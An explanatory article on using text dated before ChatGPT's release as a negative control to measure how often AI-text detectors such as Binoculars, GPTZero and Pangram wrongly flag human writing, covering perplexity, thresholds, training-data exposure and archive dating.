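# Using pre-chatbot archives to measure how often AI-text detectors wrongly flag human writing

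## What a false positive is, and why old text can measure it

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. A language model is software, like that behind ChatGPT, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Schools and publishers have turned to detectors since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Detectors sometimes label a text as AI-written when a person wrote it unaided, an error called a false positive.

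Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) introduced a detector called Binoculars in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* and tested it on eleven famous texts. Binoculars classifies any text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written. The United States Constitution scored 0.76, the lowest of the eleven, and Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and a passage from the television series *Cosmos* also fell below the threshold. The Constitution's result is a false positive, meaning human writing flagged as machine-written, because no language model existed in 1787.

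The same reasoning protects less famous authors. Janelle Shane, who blogs about the oddities of AI, put part of her 2019 book into two detectors, and one rated it "very likely to be AI-written", as Pastis (2023) reported in *Don't use AI detectors for anything important*. Another result gave 98.7% confidence that a machine had produced a passage from the book, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). Shane can point to the year of publication as evidence that she wrote it. The same NPR report describes how several detectors flagged a sample that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, had prepared for a prospective client. McGraw said she had written it herself, but the sample was new and unpublished, so she had no early publication date to support her.

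### Scores, flags and rates

A detector outputs a score, and it is often unclear what the number means. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) asks whether "98% AI-generated" means the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks AI-like. Binoculars' score is instead a ratio, and a low value suggests that a machine wrote the text.

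Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which a text becomes suspect. A flag is the verdict "AI-written" under a stated threshold and label. The label has to be stated because many detectors offer more than two. The commercial detector GPTZero, for example, sorts documents into "AI written", "human" and "mixed", and attaches a confidence level. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program, and counted an essay as flagged only if the result was "AI written" with high confidence. Counting "mixed" as well would have caught more partial AI use, but put more human writers at risk of being wrongly flagged.

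A detector may cut a long text into windows, often of some hundreds of words, and score each one separately. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on GPT-2, found small gains in accuracy from scoring several sections of a text and combining the results. They also found that accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 English words, so a window cannot be very short. Whoever runs the detector must decide whether one suspicious window is enough to flag a whole paper.

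With the threshold fixed, errors become a matter of counting. Suppose a detector goes through 1,500 texts, and the tester knows the origin of each (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| AI-written | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 99%. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%, so the false-negative rate is 20%. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, name the false-positive and false-negative rates as the two statistics that anyone planning to use a detector must consider. Each rate comes from a single row of the table, so a tester who has only human-written texts can still measure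 the false-positive rate.

Of the 410 flagged texts, 400 are AI-written, so the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is 98%. This figure depends on prevalence, the share of all the texts that are AI-written, which here is one third. If there were 5 AI-written texts instead of 500, the same detector would flag about 4 of them along with the same 10 human ones, and fewer than a third of its flags would be right. Its false-positive rate would still be 1%, so that rate alone doesn't give the chance that a flagged writer is innocent.

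### How detectors reach a score

The oldest approach measures how predictable a text is. The reasoning, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI for generating fake news could also help detect it* (2019), is that language models write by predicting the next word, so a passage whose words a model predicts easily probably came from a model. The detector first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model then processes them from left to right, assigning a probability at each position to every token that could come next. The detector records the probability of the token that actually came next.

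The tool GLTR (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) also records the token's rank among the model's candidates and the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the model spread probability across those candidates. GLTR colours a word green if it was among the ten most likely, yellow if it was in the top hundred, red if it was in the top thousand, and purple otherwise. A sample from GPT-2 came out almost entirely green and yellow, while a *New York Times* article had far more red and purple. Across fifty articles from each of six sources, three human and three automated, the human texts used words from outside the top hundred 2.41 times as often as the automated ones. Text generators use fewer of these words because they mostly pick from the top of the list, which seems necessary for fluent output.

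Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For a text of L tokens, with p the probability that the model gave to each token that actually appeared,

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × (sum of log p over all L tokens),

and perplexity is the exponential of that. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the actual tokens a probability of one half on (geometric) average. The Constitution's log-perplexity in the Binoculars test was 0.668, which works out at slightly more than one half per token. For the first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* it was 2.72, or about one fifteenth.

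This is where human writers get into trouble. Here are two invented sentences:

> Please do not hesitate to contact me if you have any questions.

> My aunt hesitates only at roundabouts and in the presence of geese.

Suppose a person wrote both sentences without help, and a model gives the words of the first an average probability of 1/2 and those of the second 1/50. Their perplexities are then 2 and 50. A detector that flags everything below 10 will wrongly flag the first sentence and pass the second. The first is flagged only because many people have already put the same thought in the same words. Form letters and the methods sections of scientific papers have the same problem. Prose by people writing in a second language may have it too, a concern that became widely known after a 2023 test on essays from TOEFL, an English exam.

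Text that a model has memorised is the extreme case. Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, told Ars Technica that the Constitution appears repeatedly in the training data of many language models. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave NPR a similar explanation for Shane's result, saying that text from a model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model. A famous old text is therefore a harsher test than an obscure one.

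Raw perplexity has another weakness, which Hans and colleagues call the capybara problem. Ask a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the answer will contain unlikely words because the request did. A detector never sees the request. It finds a surprising text and takes it for human work. Binoculars deals with this by comparing two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with extra training in following instructions. It is a "zero-shot" method, meaning that it needs no training on examples of AI-written text. The calculation has three steps:

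1. Compute the log-perplexity of the text under Falcon-7B-Instruct.
2. Compute how surprising the text would have been, on average, to Falcon-7B-Instruct if Falcon-7B had chosen each next token. This is the log cross-perplexity, −(1/L) × (sum over positions, and over every possible token v, of q(v) log p(v)), where q stands for Falcon-7B's probabilities and p for Falcon-7B-Instruct's.
3. Divide the first figure by the second, and flag the text if the result is below 0.901.

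The second figure serves as a baseline for how odd the subject is. Human writing strays further from the model's expectations than a sibling model would, and its ratio averages around 1. A GPT-4 text about a capybara had an unusually high log-perplexity of 2.20, but its ratio was 0.73, and Binoculars correctly flagged it. For the Constitution, the ratio is 0.6680 divided by 0.8789, or 0.76. The baseline is low, but the actual words are even more predictable, so dividing by it does not prevent a false positive on a memorised text.

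Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Mozilla then ran it on a different public collection of human and AI-written texts and got a false-positive rate of about 0.7%, or one in 140. Cutting the texts to the length at which Binoculars works best lowered the rate only to 0.4%. Both measurements can be right, because a false-positive rate depends on the kind of text as well as the detector. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the same detector will wrongly flag other kinds of writing.

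Classifiers, the other large family of detectors, learn to tell human text from AI text using labelled examples. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes a typical method. The company gathered human-written texts, split each into a prompt and a response, and had a range of language models answer the same prompts. It then fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing one further) to distinguish the human responses from the machine ones, and set a high threshold so that the classifier would flag text only when very confident. Such a classifier learns whatever features separate the two sets of responses, without anyone writing the rules. On text unlike its training examples it can be, in OpenAI's words, "extremely confident in a wrong prediction".

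Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into these same families: token statistics, zero-shot methods and classifiers. A newer option is to ask a general-purpose chatbot. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single document and a fixed prompt. The prompt asked, among other things, what share of the prose came from AI, and they counted a share of 0.5 or more as AI. Of 9,687 English documents that they trusted to be human, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one and Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained detector, flagged none.

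Early detectors were less accurate. In November 2019 OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 together with a classifier, built on a model called RoBERTa, that detected about 95% of GPT-2's output. OpenAI wrote that this was too low for the detector to be used alone. A few months earlier, it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The 2019 classifier did badly when Park and colleagues ran it on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022, flagging 93.1% of them. On 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI released the classifier trained on paired responses. On OpenAI's own set of difficult English texts, it flagged 26% of the AI-written ones and 9% of the human-written ones, so in a sample with equal numbers of each, about a quarter of the texts it flagged would have been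 human-written. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

### Who really wrote it

All of these rates depend on the tester knowing who wrote the test texts, which is hard to establish for writing since November 2022. After testing their trusted documents, Desai and colleagues turned to 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of them. These may be false positives or AI-written articles that Pangram missed, and the researchers note that no one can independently verify who wrote them.

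Asking writers whether they used AI does not reliably show who did. The master's program that Isley and colleagues studied required applicants to sign a statement that they had completed the application without prohibited help, and from 2023 the statement covered generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. Its record on older essays makes errors on that scale implausible, so many of the signed statements were probably false. Confessions are also a biased sample, because they come mostly from people who have already been accused, often because of a detector, and so include few of the AI users whom nobody suspected. People who keep denying that they used AI may be innocent or may be refusing to admit it.

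Teachers' suspicions are a weak and biased source of labels. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of a set of essays. The ratings reached an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Even that figure measures agreement with a detector, because the researchers had sorted the essays by GPTZero's verdicts. Readers and detectors may well react to the same features, such as smooth grammar and stock phrases. If a tester treated suspicions as the truth, a careful student who writes that way would be both suspected and flagged, and the tester would count a false positive as a correct detection.

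### A date in place of proof

To find out how often a virus test gives a false positive, a technician runs it on a negative control, a sample known to contain no virus. Every positive result on that sample is an error. A pre-chatbot archive, a collection of texts reliably dated to before ChatGPT's release or to an earlier cut-off, can serve as a negative control for AI-text detectors. Park and colleagues used the 2018–2022 manuscripts as one and counted every flag as a false positive. Isley and colleagues had essays from three admissions cycles before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT, the last with a deadline one day after its release. GPTZero flagged virtually none of them.

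A pre-chatbot date can substitute for proof of authorship because it does not depend on anyone's honesty or on a reader's judgment of style. It also applies to every text in the collection, including the dull and formulaic ones, so the tester does not have to select texts that seem human, which would leave out those most likely to be flagged.

Old text can measure only false positives. It contains no AI-written text, so it can't show how much of that a detector misses. A program that labeled everything "human" would have a perfect record on any pre-chatbot archive, but it would never catch AI-written text. Isley and colleagues note that a detector tuned to flag few human essays may miss many AI-written ones, so their 56% is probably an underestimate. Measuring these misses, or false negatives, requires a separate test on text from known generators. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*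 (2026) measures the two rates on different data because false positives depend on the kind of human text, and false negatives depend on the model that produced the machine text.

Pre-chatbot archives also contain a little machine-written text, because language models existed before ChatGPT and a few people used them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses 30 web crawls from before January 2022 as its control and counts any machine-written text flagged in them as a false positive, which makes the measured rate a little too high. Overestimating is the safer error for a tester who wants to know the worst-case rate at which a detector flags human writing.

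Old text could also understate the false-positive rate when the detector is a chatbot, because a chatbot can use dates in the text as well as its style. Desai and colleagues found that in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 argued that the text must predate language models because of a date in it. A chatbot that relied on such clues would do better on an archive than on a new essay. To test for this, they changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol each changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose, no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt again, and the same held for verdicts on who had the ideas. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 30 of its verdicts on the ideas, 29 of them to AI.

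## Choosing an archive and checking that it is clean

To use old text as a negative control, researchers have to decide how old it must be, find evidence that it is that old, and work out whether the detector was trained on it. The last task is the hardest, because the easiest old text to collect is on the public web, where detector makers also collect theirs.

### The cut-off date

The latest possible cut-off is ChatGPT's release date, 30 November 2022. It gives the largest archive and the one closest in subject and vocabulary to present-day writing, but it also includes the most text from earlier language models. By then, anyone able to run GPT-2 had been free to do so for three years. GPT-3 followed in June 2020, at first only for people OpenAI admitted from a waiting list, and from November 2021 for almost any developer who signed up. Companies used it to build tools for writing advertisements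 and blog posts, and some of their customers published the output. There is therefore some risk that a product description from the summer of 2022 is machine-written, but very little risk for a school essay from the same month.

A cut-off of January 2022 leaves only a few weeks in which GPT-3 was openly available. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses this cut-off and excludes from its control sample the five of its 71 web crawls that fall between that date and ChatGPT's release. A cut-off of January 2020 would exclude GPT-3 and leave only GPT-2 and cruder generators. It would also exclude the last two or three years of human writing before ChatGPT, including nearly everything people wrote about the pandemic in that time.

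A tester can check whether the choice of cut-off date matters by calculating the flag rate for each year of the archive. If GPT-3 text is inflating the count of false flags, the rate should rise between 2020 and November 2022, especially in marketing copy. If the rate stays level, the later cut-off is probably safe and gives a bigger sample.

None of these dates excludes older writing software, such as the grammar checker Grammarly (2009) and the paraphrasing tool QuillBot (2017). Grammar-checked writing belongs in the archive, because someone who let a program fix their commas in 2019 still wrote the text, and an accusation of chatbot use would be false. Paraphrased text is harder to classify, because a student who ran someone else's article through QuillBot did not really write the result, though no chatbot did either. Such texts are probably rare in most archives, and counting them as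 human can only raise the measured false-positive rate.

A passage from 2019 has an advantage over a new one because it predates Grammarly's generative rewriting, which has been available since 2023. In *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, Markus Brinsa (2026) describes writing a new passage and using only Grammarly on it, for typos and punctuation. Pangram rated the passage 100% AI, and an outsider cannot tell whether it reacted to Brinsa's prose or to something Grammarly changed.

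Template pages also pass any date test. Shop listings, weather pages and legal notices often consist of stock sentences with a few details filled in. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that false positives cluster within particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to site templates. A flag on such a page from 2019 is still an error, since no language model wrote it, but it is of little use to a university that wants to know how often the detector wrongly flags essays. The tester should exclude such pages by type before running the detector, because someone who removes pages after seeing the flags is likely to discard the detector's mistakes on suitable text as well.

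### Proof of date

The date on a web page is only a claim by the page's owner. Blog software lets an author enter any publication date, and a site that rewrites a 2018 article in 2024 may keep the 2018 date. A copy of the exact text that someone else saved at the time is better evidence.

The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, stores each copy with its time of capture. A passage in a copy from 2021 existed in 2021, even if the live page has changed since. The tester should therefore take the text from the saved copy. The research institute Epoch AI did this for its test passages, checking each one against the archived source by word overlap and publication date.

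Crawls give the same kind of evidence in bulk. Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly scans the public web and publishes the results, records when it fetched each page. Many text collections are built from its scans, but their dates are useful only if they keep the fetch times. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Common Crawl into FineWeb, a public collection for training language models. It found one of them there, with a timestamp that matched the original capture to the second, so both records came from the same fetch. A tester could select FineWeb pages by date after repeating this check on a larger sample.

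The page came from Nepenthes, a program that traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of generated pages. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's quality filters, 3.0% of the archived maze pages passed. Those pages date from 2025, but spammers were generating nonsense for search engines long before language models existed, so an old capture date and a quality filter together don't guarantee that a person wrote a page.

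The server arXiv hosts preprints, which are research papers posted online before formal publication. It keeps every version of a paper with its date, but a link without a version number leads to the newest. A paper first posted in 2021 and revised in 2024 may therefore contain chatbot-polished sentences under a 2021 identifier, so the tester needs the last version from before the cut-off. Abstracts can have the same problem, because a bulk download can pair the date of the first version with the abstract of the latest.

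Submission records are often the strongest proof of a text's age, because the institution that receives the text dates it and the writer cannot quietly change it afterwards. Admissions portals, journal systems and courts all keep such records. Wheeler, in *Pangram is good*, gives legal briefs as an example of older writing that can serve as a control. Conference records need a closer look, because the year in a conference's name can be later than the year the text was written. Reviews for the 2022 edition of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, were written in late 2021. Reviews for the 2023 edition were written in the last weeks before ChatGPT's release, and some may have been revised after it.

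A file's date is the weakest evidence of when a document was written, because copying the file can reset the date and anyone can change a computer's clock. An email with the document attached, or an upload to a school's learning platform, is much better evidence.

An old document can also contain machine-written text that was added later. In their public datasets, Desai and colleagues found pre-2022 web snippets with AI-written summaries appended. They removed these, along with machine-translated spam and all non-English documents, which together made up 2,002 of their 11,689 human documents (17%). Their near-zero false-positive rates are therefore for English text that passed this screening, and the same detectors would probably flag a larger share of an unscreened web archive.

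The tester's own tools can also add machine-written text. The blogger veryfineprint, in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, scanned 45 old printed books and used Mistral's AI service to turn the page images into text. The service invented tables, one of them in Chinese, for pages that were blank. Pangram flagged four windows of the resulting text, one as AI and three as AI-assisted, and all four flags came from these invented tables. Anyone who counted flags without checking the page images would have recorded four false positives.

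Besides comparing each text with a dated copy, a tester can search the archive for signs of later additions, such as mentions of events after the cut-off or a chatbot's stock apologies. It also helps to read every flagged text in full, plus a random sample of unflagged ones. If the tester reads only the flagged texts, any added material will seem to explain the flags, even if it is just as common in the texts that passed.

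### Texts that the detector has already met

A trained classifier's results on text from its own training set will probably overstate its accuracy on new writing, because it has already been given the correct label for each of those texts.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* shows how much training on part of an archive can affect a detector's results, though for sensitivity and not for false positives. One detector it tested, an open model from Pangram, had trained on part of a collection called EditLens. The model's sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text was 0.899 when the test included other texts from EditLens and 0.725 when it did not. The researchers still used EditLens to test Binoculars, which does not train on labelled examples. Exposure has to be judged separately for each pairing of detector and archive.

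The EditLens test texts came from the same collection as the model's training texts, though the texts themselves were different. This matters for archives too, because a classifier can learn the quirks of a collection. Bradley Emi (2025) gives an example in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. In Pangram's early days, the company added Wikipedia articles to its training data from a dataset that had mangled the phonetic spellings of names in the human articles. The model learned to use the mangled spellings as a sign of human writing. It did very well on unseen articles from the same dataset but badly on Wikipedia articles that staff had collected by hand.

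Setting aside test documents does not solve this problem. *RAID* (2024), a widely used benchmark by Liam Dugan and colleagues, pairs human texts of eight kinds with machine-written versions. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition based on it, tested detectors on 200 human documents of each kind. The organisers checked that none of these documents appeared in the training data, so a detector could not benefit from remembering a particular document. But the test and training documents came from the same sources, so any formatting quirk would appear in both.

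Pangram has acknowledged the exposure problem. In November 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported a false-positive rate of 0% on all available papers from before 2022 at two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Emi added that some of these papers, but not all, were in Pangram's training set, and concluded that the true rate was very close to zero. That may well be right, but only the papers outside the training set are evidence for it, and Emi doesn't say how many there were. If there were 10,000 papers and Pangram had trained on 7,000 (both figures are invented), the finding would be no errors in 3,000 papers, which is still good but much weaker evidence. Emi also ran a newer Pangram model on the ICLR 2022 reviews, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated.

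Other public archives may also have been used to train a detector. Pangram has written that it takes its known human text from 2021 and earlier to keep AI writing out of its training data. Testers choose a January 2022 cut-off for the same reason, so they and the company are looking for the same texts. Pangram trains on only part of what exists, but a tester can't know which part.

There is a second reason to expect flattering results from public archives. In the post on false positives, Emi explains that Pangram searches very large internet datasets for human texts that resemble AI writing, generates AI texts that resemble them, and trains on both. Emi credits this method with most of Pangram's low error rate, and it should also help with new writing. But it corrects errors first on the kind of text that testers can download, so a private collection of essays might reveal mistakes that the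 company has already fixed in public material.

### Texts that a language model has memorised

Detectors that rely on perplexity have the opposite bias. They may flag a text that their language model has memorised, as Binoculars did with the Constitution, because training raises the probability that a model gives to the words in its training texts and so lowers their perplexity.

Emi (2025), in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, ran GPT-2 on the Declaration of Independence and found low perplexity throughout, with the lowest in the first sentence, which is also the most quoted. Emi works for a company that competes with perplexity-based detectors, but Hans and colleagues, who made one called Binoculars, accept the point. They describe memorised text as both human-written and likely to be generated by a language model, and add that flagging it might even be desirable in a plagiarism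 checker.

The Binoculars paper also compares two Bob Dylan songs. The famous "Blowin' in the Wind" had a log-perplexity of about 1.1, while the unreleased "To Fall in Love With You" had 3.3. After adjusting for how predictable the subject was, Binoculars scored them 0.92 and 1.01. Both passed as human, but the famous song only just cleared the threshold of 0.901. Extracts from *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Crime and Punishment* scored 0.99, well above the threshold, so fame alone is not enough to cause a flag. The model must have been trained on the same words many times, which is more likely for a short lyric or a founding document than for a chapter of a long novel.

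An ordinary forum post or student essay runs little risk of this bias, even if the language model saw it once in training. The bias could be serious for an archive of speeches, scripture, lyrics, standard contracts or Wikipedia articles. *RAID* limited its scientific abstracts to papers from 2023 or later so that the language models could not have memorised them. By then, however, some researchers were writing abstracts with ChatGPT, so the 1,966 abstracts among *RAID*'s roughly 15,000 human texts are unsuitable as a pre-chatbot archive.

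Classifiers have the same problem. Text published after a detector's training is certain to be new to it, but may be machine-written. Desai and colleagues tested their detectors on 200 stories published or generated after the detectors' training ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in their public datasets. This suggests that having seen the text before explains little of those detectors' success, at least on fiction. It doesn't settle the false-positive rate, because the new stories are too recent for their dates to show that a person wrote them.

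### The Declaration of Independence and *Moby-Dick*

Famous historic texts are popular tests because nobody can dispute that people wrote them. According to The Dallas Express, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2024 that the detector ZeroGPT had rated the Declaration of Independence 97.93% AI-generated. In *Mind Readings*, Christopher Penn ran several paragraphs of Alexander Hamilton's *Federalist* No. 8 (1787) through five free detectors. ZeroGPT rated them 64% AI, and the other four did not flag them. ZeroGPT rated a 1924 *New York Times* opinion piece 0% AI.

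Memorisation could explain these results, since the founding documents of the United States are all over the web. But Penn also tested two school essays by his own child, from 2021 and April 2022, which had never been online. ZeroGPT rated them 49% and 72% AI, and a second detector, Copyleaks, also flagged the 2022 essay. Language models could not have memorised these essays, so something else in the writing must have triggered the detectors. Two essays by one student are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but they are more relevant to the risk to students than the Declaration is.

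When a detector labels the Declaration as human, the result may be even less informative. Emi writes that Pangram will not release a new version unless it labels the Declaration, famous lines of literature and the company's own web pages as human. Customers therefore only get versions that have already passed, so running the Declaration through them again tests nothing new.

The *Moby-Dick* case is stranger, because the detector was Pangram, which does not work by perplexity. Brinsa scanned the whole novel for a client. The detector did not accept the book in one piece, so Brinsa split it into blocks and added up the results, which put 44% of the book on the AI side. Brinsa attributes this figure to the procedure, since the size of the blocks, their boundaries and the way of adding up the results all affect it. As Brinsa points out, training on Melville should also make a classifier better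 at recognising Melville, which would lower the figure.

That 44% is hard to reconcile with the result for the 45 scanned books, where Pangram made no mistakes on the books' own text. Perhaps Melville's prose confuses the detector, or perhaps there was an error in copying the text, splitting it into blocks or totaling the results. The novel is out of copyright, so anyone can repeat the test and report the edition, detector version and block size. Until someone does, the result is a reason to distrust a single Pangram verdict on old literary prose, but it isn't enough to estimate how often Pangram errs.

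These cases can't show how often a detector flags ordinary writing, because people chose famous texts and reported the results that were startling. When a detector correctly identifies *Middlemarch* as human writing, people have little reason to report it. The cases do show that a high score can be completely wrong, so a high score is not proof that AI wrote a text.

### Finding old text that is new to the detector

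The best remedy is old text that has never been public. Penn recommends using writing that has sat on a hard drive, such as unpublished papers and private emails. Schools and universities hold much more text like this, including exam scripts, coursework and admissions essays. Isley and colleagues used this kind of text when they tested admissions essays, as did Park and colleagues when they took manuscripts from an editing service.

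Many universities have sent coursework to Turnitin for plagiarism checks, and Turnitin also sells an AI detector, so it may already have seen private archives that most companies have not. Testing a commercial detector creates the same risk, because the university has to send the company every essay it tests. Unless the contract forbids the company to keep the texts or train on them, the archive may be usable for only one test. Removing names before sending the essays protects the writers, whose permission the university may also need.

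Printed books that nobody has digitised are another source. veryfineprint bought old books that had no e-book on Amazon and no copy on archive.org, cut off the spines and scanned the pages, which yielded 2.9 million words in 8,029 windows. Excluding the invented tables, Pangram flagged none of the windows. If it had passed older books only because they were in its training set, it should have flagged many of these. Some of the books may have been scanned elsewhere, for example by Google Books, but it is unlikely that all of them were in Pangram's training set.

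The books are less informative about the exact rate. Pangram advertises one false positive in 10,000, which would mean an average of 0.8 errors in 8,029 windows. If the true rate were twice that, a test of this size would still find no errors about one time in five, assuming that errors in different windows are independent. Detectors may also recognise the edited work of published authors as human more easily than they recognise student writing.

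A chatbot can sometimes recognise the writer of a text it has not seen before. Desai and colleagues had access, with ethics approval, to about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them, presumably from the reviewers' other writing. A chatbot that recognises a writer's style might be more likely to label the text human, although the researchers did not test this. Students are unlikely to benefit, since Claude Opus 5.5 could not identify the author of any of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it.

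A tester who has both public and private texts of the same kind can check for exposure directly by comparing how often the detector flags each set. If it flags 0.1% of published student essays and 1% of similar unpublished ones, the 0.1% probably understates how often it wrongly flags student essays. The two sets must match in length, subject and type of student, or the difference could come from those.

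A second detector helps with the other danger, machine-written text in the archive. Suppose the first detector flags 40 of 5,000 old texts (these figures are also invented). If GPT-3 had written all 40, a second detector that catches 90% of GPT-3's output should flag about 36 of them. If it flags only one, nearly all the others are errors by the first detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used a similar check to support its assumption that the flags in its old crawls were false positives.

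Checking the archive with a second detector works only if that detector can recognise text from old models, which a recent product may not have been trained on. The tester can use *RAID* to find out, because its machine-written half includes output from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The second detector should also work differently from the first, and preferably come from another company. If both flag the same text, the tester still has to investigate, because two detectors can wrongly flag the same plain, formulaic human prose. Deleting every text that both flag would remove some of the false positives the tester is trying to find.

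### How the usual sources compare

| Source | Proof of date | Likely exposure | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Strong if the school has upload or exam records | Low for unpublished work, high for published collections | Students, often including second-language writers |
| Preprints | Strong if the tester takes the version from before the cut-off | High, since they are free to download in bulk | Researchers, often several per paper and many of them second-language writers |
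| News | Good from archived copies, weak from live pages | High, and agency stories may be repeated on many sites | Professional journalists, with editors |
| Forums | Good if the platform records posting times and edits | High for large public forums | Mostly amateurs, writing short and informal posts |
| Web crawls | Strong, from the time of capture | High, since both language models and detectors may train on them | Anyone, including businesses, translators and spammers |
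| Human half of *RAID* | Uneven, and unusable for abstracts | Very high, as a public benchmark for detectors | A mixture, from journalists to Reddit users and amateur poets |
| Books that nobody has digitised | Strong, from the printed date | Low | Published authors, in older styles |

Researchers often use *RAID* for a quick check, but not all of its human texts are sure to predate chatbots. Its news articles come from a collection published in 2006, its film reviews from one published in 2011 and its Reddit posts from one published in 2017, so these are all old enough. Its Wikipedia introductions come from a collection published in 2023, so a tester would have to find out when Wikipedia's editors wrote them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles from *RAID*, and neither detector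 made a mistake. But *RAID* had been public for about two years by then, so both companies could have trained their detectors on it, and some of the abstracts may not have been purely human work.

For a university, its own dated coursework is usually the best choice, because it is the least likely to be in the detector's training data and comes from the same kind of writer as the essays the detector will judge. However, a department may have only a few hundred essays from before the cut-off, too few to measure a very low false-positive rate. Preprints and web crawls can supply millions of texts, but their writers are different and the detector may have trained on some of them. A tester with the resources should run the detector on both kinds of archive and report the two rates separately.

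## Running the detector the way it will be used

Pangram 3.1's false-positive rate in the admissions study by Isley and colleagues depends on what counts as a flag and whether the tester counts essays or applicants. In 2022, the study's last control cycle, the detector labelled 0.1% of essays "AI", but 11.9% of applicants had at least one essay labelled "AI" or "mixed".

A false-positive rate depends on the whole procedure, including the detector version, the threshold, the label that counts as a flag, the way text is cleaned and split into windows, and whether passages, documents or people are judged. To learn how often it will wrongly flag students, a university has to run its archive through the same steps it plans to use on new essays.

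### Detectors and versions

The share of human writing wrongly flagged can depend greatly on the detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran two detectors on the same 20,100 web pages from before 2022. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of them, and an open model flagged 1,593. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged none of them, while a method based on the chatbot model GPT-5 Nano flagged 46.7%.

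Versions of one product also differ. Pangram (2026) reports releasing version 3.3 on 13 May 2026, 3.3.1 on 15 May and 3.3.2 on 18 May. Version 3.3.1 changed only how the software divides documents of more than 450 words. Version 3.3.2 fixed a bug and changed the verdict on up to 3% of texts. If even a few of those changes fell on human writing, a detector that had wrongly flagged one human text in a thousand could have an error rate several times higher or lower.

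The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reported the company's figure of one false positive in about 24,000 documents for Pangram 4, a rate 14 times lower than its predecessor's. Pangram kept version 3 available only until 30 September 2026, so the rates Isley and colleagues measured with version 3.1 are for a detector that universities can no longer choose.

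### What the threshold does

Many detectors give a score between 0 and 1, and 0.5 looks like a natural place to draw the line. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, reproduce the false-positive rates of several free detectors on the human texts in *RAID*, at four thresholds. Five of them are:

| Detector | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
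| LLMDet | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.70% |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on GPT-2 text | 6.14% | 2.91% | 1.46% | 0.25% |
| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

GLTR, the tool that colours words by how predictable they are, flags every human text at 0.25 and one in 2,000 at 0.95. LLMDet still flags three quarters of them at 0.95. A score of 0.5 clearly does not mean an even chance that a machine wrote the text. (The benchmark flags high scores for every detector, so the Binoculars row uses a different scale from the one on which it flags texts below 0.901.)

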